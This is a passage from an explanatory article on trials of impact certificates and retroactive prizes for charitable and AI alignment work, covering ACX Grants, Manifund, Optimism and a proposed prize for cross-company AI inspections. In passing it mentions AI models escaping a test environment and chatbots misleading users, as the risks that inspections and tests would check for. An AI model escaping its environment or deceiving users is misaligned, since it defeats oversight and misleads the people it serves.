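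At those prices, only one project made a profit for its investors. The organisers then raised their offers for two others that they particularly liked, so three of the 18 made money. In total, the organisers valued the projects at $31,125, or 94 cents for every dollar invested. The investors received less than that because some founders had kept shares.

The most profitable project was a course on rationality and effective altruism at the University of Maryland. Its teacher, Max Morawski, had expected about 10 students and got 60. An investor had bought the whole certificate for $300, and the judges valued it at $7,500. Because Morawski had sold every share, the investor received the full $7,500, and Alexander invited Morawski to ask for help with his other expenses.

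Astral Codex Ten gave the trial 4 out of 10, mainly because the organisers disagreed with the investors' choices. Investors put the most money, $8,000, into subsidising bets on Polymarket, a prediction market, and the judges struggled to see why that was useful. Nobody invested in the Base Rate Times, a news site based on prediction markets, because its founder valued it at $20,000. He built it anyway, and the judges thought it was worth $6,000, making it the second-best project in the market. An ordinary grant could have covered its costs without agreement on a valuation.

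The judges also disagreed about a project like the long shot, a much more ambitious certificate market for investigative journalism in India, which Devansh Mehta was building. Four judges valued it relatively low, but Marcus Abramovitch, the trader who later became a regrantor, recommended $50,000. The median was $1,000, so his opinion had almost no effect, while the average would have been at least $10,000.

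Mehta's project was unfinished, so the judges had to guess how it would turn out, as a grant panel would. Alexander offered Mehta and his main investor a choice between taking the $1,000 and keeping the certificate. If they kept it, he would pay up to $10,000 if the project later succeeded and nothing if it failed. A funder of alignment research would often have to choose between paying early and waiting for results, because few high-risk projects are finished after six months.

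### A market for rejected proposals

The next trial accompanied the 2024 round of ACX Grants. Alexander and his advisers gave $1.35 million directly to 33 projects. Applicants they turned down could offer certificates, and investors funded 12 of more than 50 proposals with about $50,000 in total. The proposals included a YouTube series that would cover AI risk and a plan to promote a Harry Potter fan novel in India. The Long-Term Future Fund had once given the same novel to olympiad winners.

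Five funders, including the Survival and Flourishing Fund, the Long-Term Future Fund and the next round of ACX Grants, expressed interest in buying successful certificates. The investors had valued the 12 projects at about $200,000 in total, so the funders would have to pay that much for the investors to break even.

Manifund, which ran the market, reported several difficulties. Alexander had already funded the obviously good projects, and the rest were hard to compare because they covered so many subjects. Nobody knew how much the funders would pay, and founders and investors found the auction confusing. To attract more interest, Manifund gave 24 volunteers $500 each to invest. They helped direct about $17,000, including an extra $5,000 that a donor gave one of them after noticing his careful comments. Most of the volunteers enjoyed it, but some strongly disliked being asked to look for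 a profit.

Investors in the 2024 market could spend their winnings only on charity. Someone who doubled $100 could give away $200 but keep none of it. Investors were therefore more like regrantors whose budgets grow when they choose well, and people who wanted to earn money had no reason to take part.

The funders were due to pay in 2025. That October, Astral Codex Ten's *ACX Grants Results 2025* (2025) announced the next round of direct grants and said that Alexander had not yet got to the certificates. By then, the investors had been waiting for about a year and a half. One of the five funders, the Long-Term Future Fund, has since closed, so investors in multi-year projects have to consider whether the buyer will still exist when the project ends.

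### Prizes without investors

A funder can also reward finished work directly, without anyone selling shares in it. A third trial, the Manifold Community Fund, suggested that this may be just as good for small projects. The fund ran from November 2023 to February 2024 and paid $16,000 to 12 projects connected with Manifold Markets. Each month the judges offered to buy certificates, but they valued only the work done so far. Nobody accepted an offer until the last round, because the founders expected their projects to be worth more later.

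The judges found the work slow and dull. Fewer took part each month, and the final valuations came a month late. Manifund also let people buy and sell shares at any time, but they could not bet against a project unless they already owned shares in it, and every certificate ended up overpriced. The best projects had received no money from investors, so a simple prize would have worked just as well.

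Certificates did no better in essay contests. Manifund let entrants in an Open Philanthropy essay contest on AI sell shares in their possible winnings, but received few submissions, none of which won. A contest with the newsletter ChinaTalk attracted no investors. By spring 2024, Manifund had not found "a use case where certs led to better funding decisions".

Cryptocurrency projects have paid for results on a much larger scale. Optimism, a network built on Ethereum, rewards people for software and other work that has already helped its users. According to Gitcoin's *funding landscape 2024*, it has given out more than 100 million of its own OP tokens over several rounds. These rounds show that a funder can repeatedly pay for past work, but they had no investors, so they provide little evidence about whether certificates can finance risky projects. Software that people already use is also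 easier to value than a new idea about how models deceive. Optimism benefits directly from better software on its network, whereas nobody profits in the same way from safer AI systems.

The Corrigibility Research Fund gives both grants and retroactive prizes. According to Manifund, it paid $27,000 for existing work in July 2026 and $48,000 in September, and hoped to award more than $60,000 in December. It had also given $132,000 in advance grants, so more than a third of its money had gone to finished work. The prizes can help unknown researchers, because the fund can read what they have written instead of asking who has worked with them. But they only help people who could afford to do the work first, and they encourage new research only if people expect more prizes. Prizes of this size would suit a paper written over a few months better than a $100,000 attempt at a proof.

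The Survival and Flourishing Fund is offering a much larger prize, of $5 million to $20 million, for starting inspections between leading AI companies. Under independent supervision, the companies would help check one another for security risks that arise before a model's release, such as leaks or a model escaping its test environment. Jaan Tallinn will give at least $5 million, and will add one dollar for every two from other funders, up to another $5 million.

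The prize suits its goal better than it would suit most alignment research, because it is fairly easy to tell whether an inspection has taken place. People can also ask the fund beforehand whether their plan would qualify, which reduces the risk that it refuses to pay. If a campaign to start inspections cost $1 million, a group with a 20 percent chance of winning a $5 million prize would break even on average. But several groups may spend money pursuing the same prize, and the inspections can't happen unless the companies agree. The fund is willing to consider grants for planned inspections, so a group without savings could still take part.

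### Company shares instead of certificates

In 2026, Chen proposed a session on the future of certificates at a conference whose speakers included Christiano and Alexander, but nobody signed up. He still thinks a certificate market is the best way known to coordinate large-scale charitable giving, but has concluded that small trials are not worth the complication. Few people can judge early projects the way startup investors do, and organising a market takes a lot of work. He hopes AI systems will make it cheaper to value unusual projects.

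Manifund now suggests that founders of charitable projects start companies instead. A small donor, such as the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, would buy shares early. If the work went well, a large donor, such as Coefficient Giving, would pay the company a prize or promise to buy its results. The large donor could also invest at a higher valuation and let the early shareholders sell. Company law already defines ownership, so the arrangement wouldn't need a new kind of certificate.

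The long shot would still need a retroactive funder if its researcher started a company. Suppose the researcher sells half of the company for $100,000. If the proof succeeds, anybody can use it, so the company has almost nothing to sell. An investor who believed in a 5 percent chance of success would break even on average only if a foundation paid the company $4 million for a successful proof, the same as with a certificate. The steady project would suit a company better, because AI companies might pay for a test that shows when a chatbot is misleading its users. The business would then depend on customers whose models it was testing. Shareholders would also have the same reason as certificate holders to ignore possible harm.

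Alexander has considered investing in the companies that ACX Grants supports, since the profits could pay for later rounds. But he would need legal help and some skill as an investor, and would have a reason to avoid funding his companies' competitors. He also suspects that a company that professional investors have turned down may not deserve the money, unless its charitable benefits make up for a weaker business. If he gives to a nonprofit that later becomes a company, the next funder gets shares and he gets nothing. He could ask in advance for a promise of shares, but doubts that it would be enforceable.

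Many of the best-known alignment groups are nonprofits, which cannot sell shares. Manifund is therefore calculating what investors would have earned if these groups had been startups. It has already done this for Timaeus, whose backers it credited with a 53-fold return. Nobody is paid these returns, which are meant to show donors whose judgement to trust. Manifund may first compare funds this way, such as Lightcone Commons and Longview, before it compares the groups they support.

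Starting a company is also a lot of work for one person with a single idea. They would have to register it, keep its accounts and find investors for one $100,000 attempt, and 95 times out of 100 the company would have nothing left to sell a year later.
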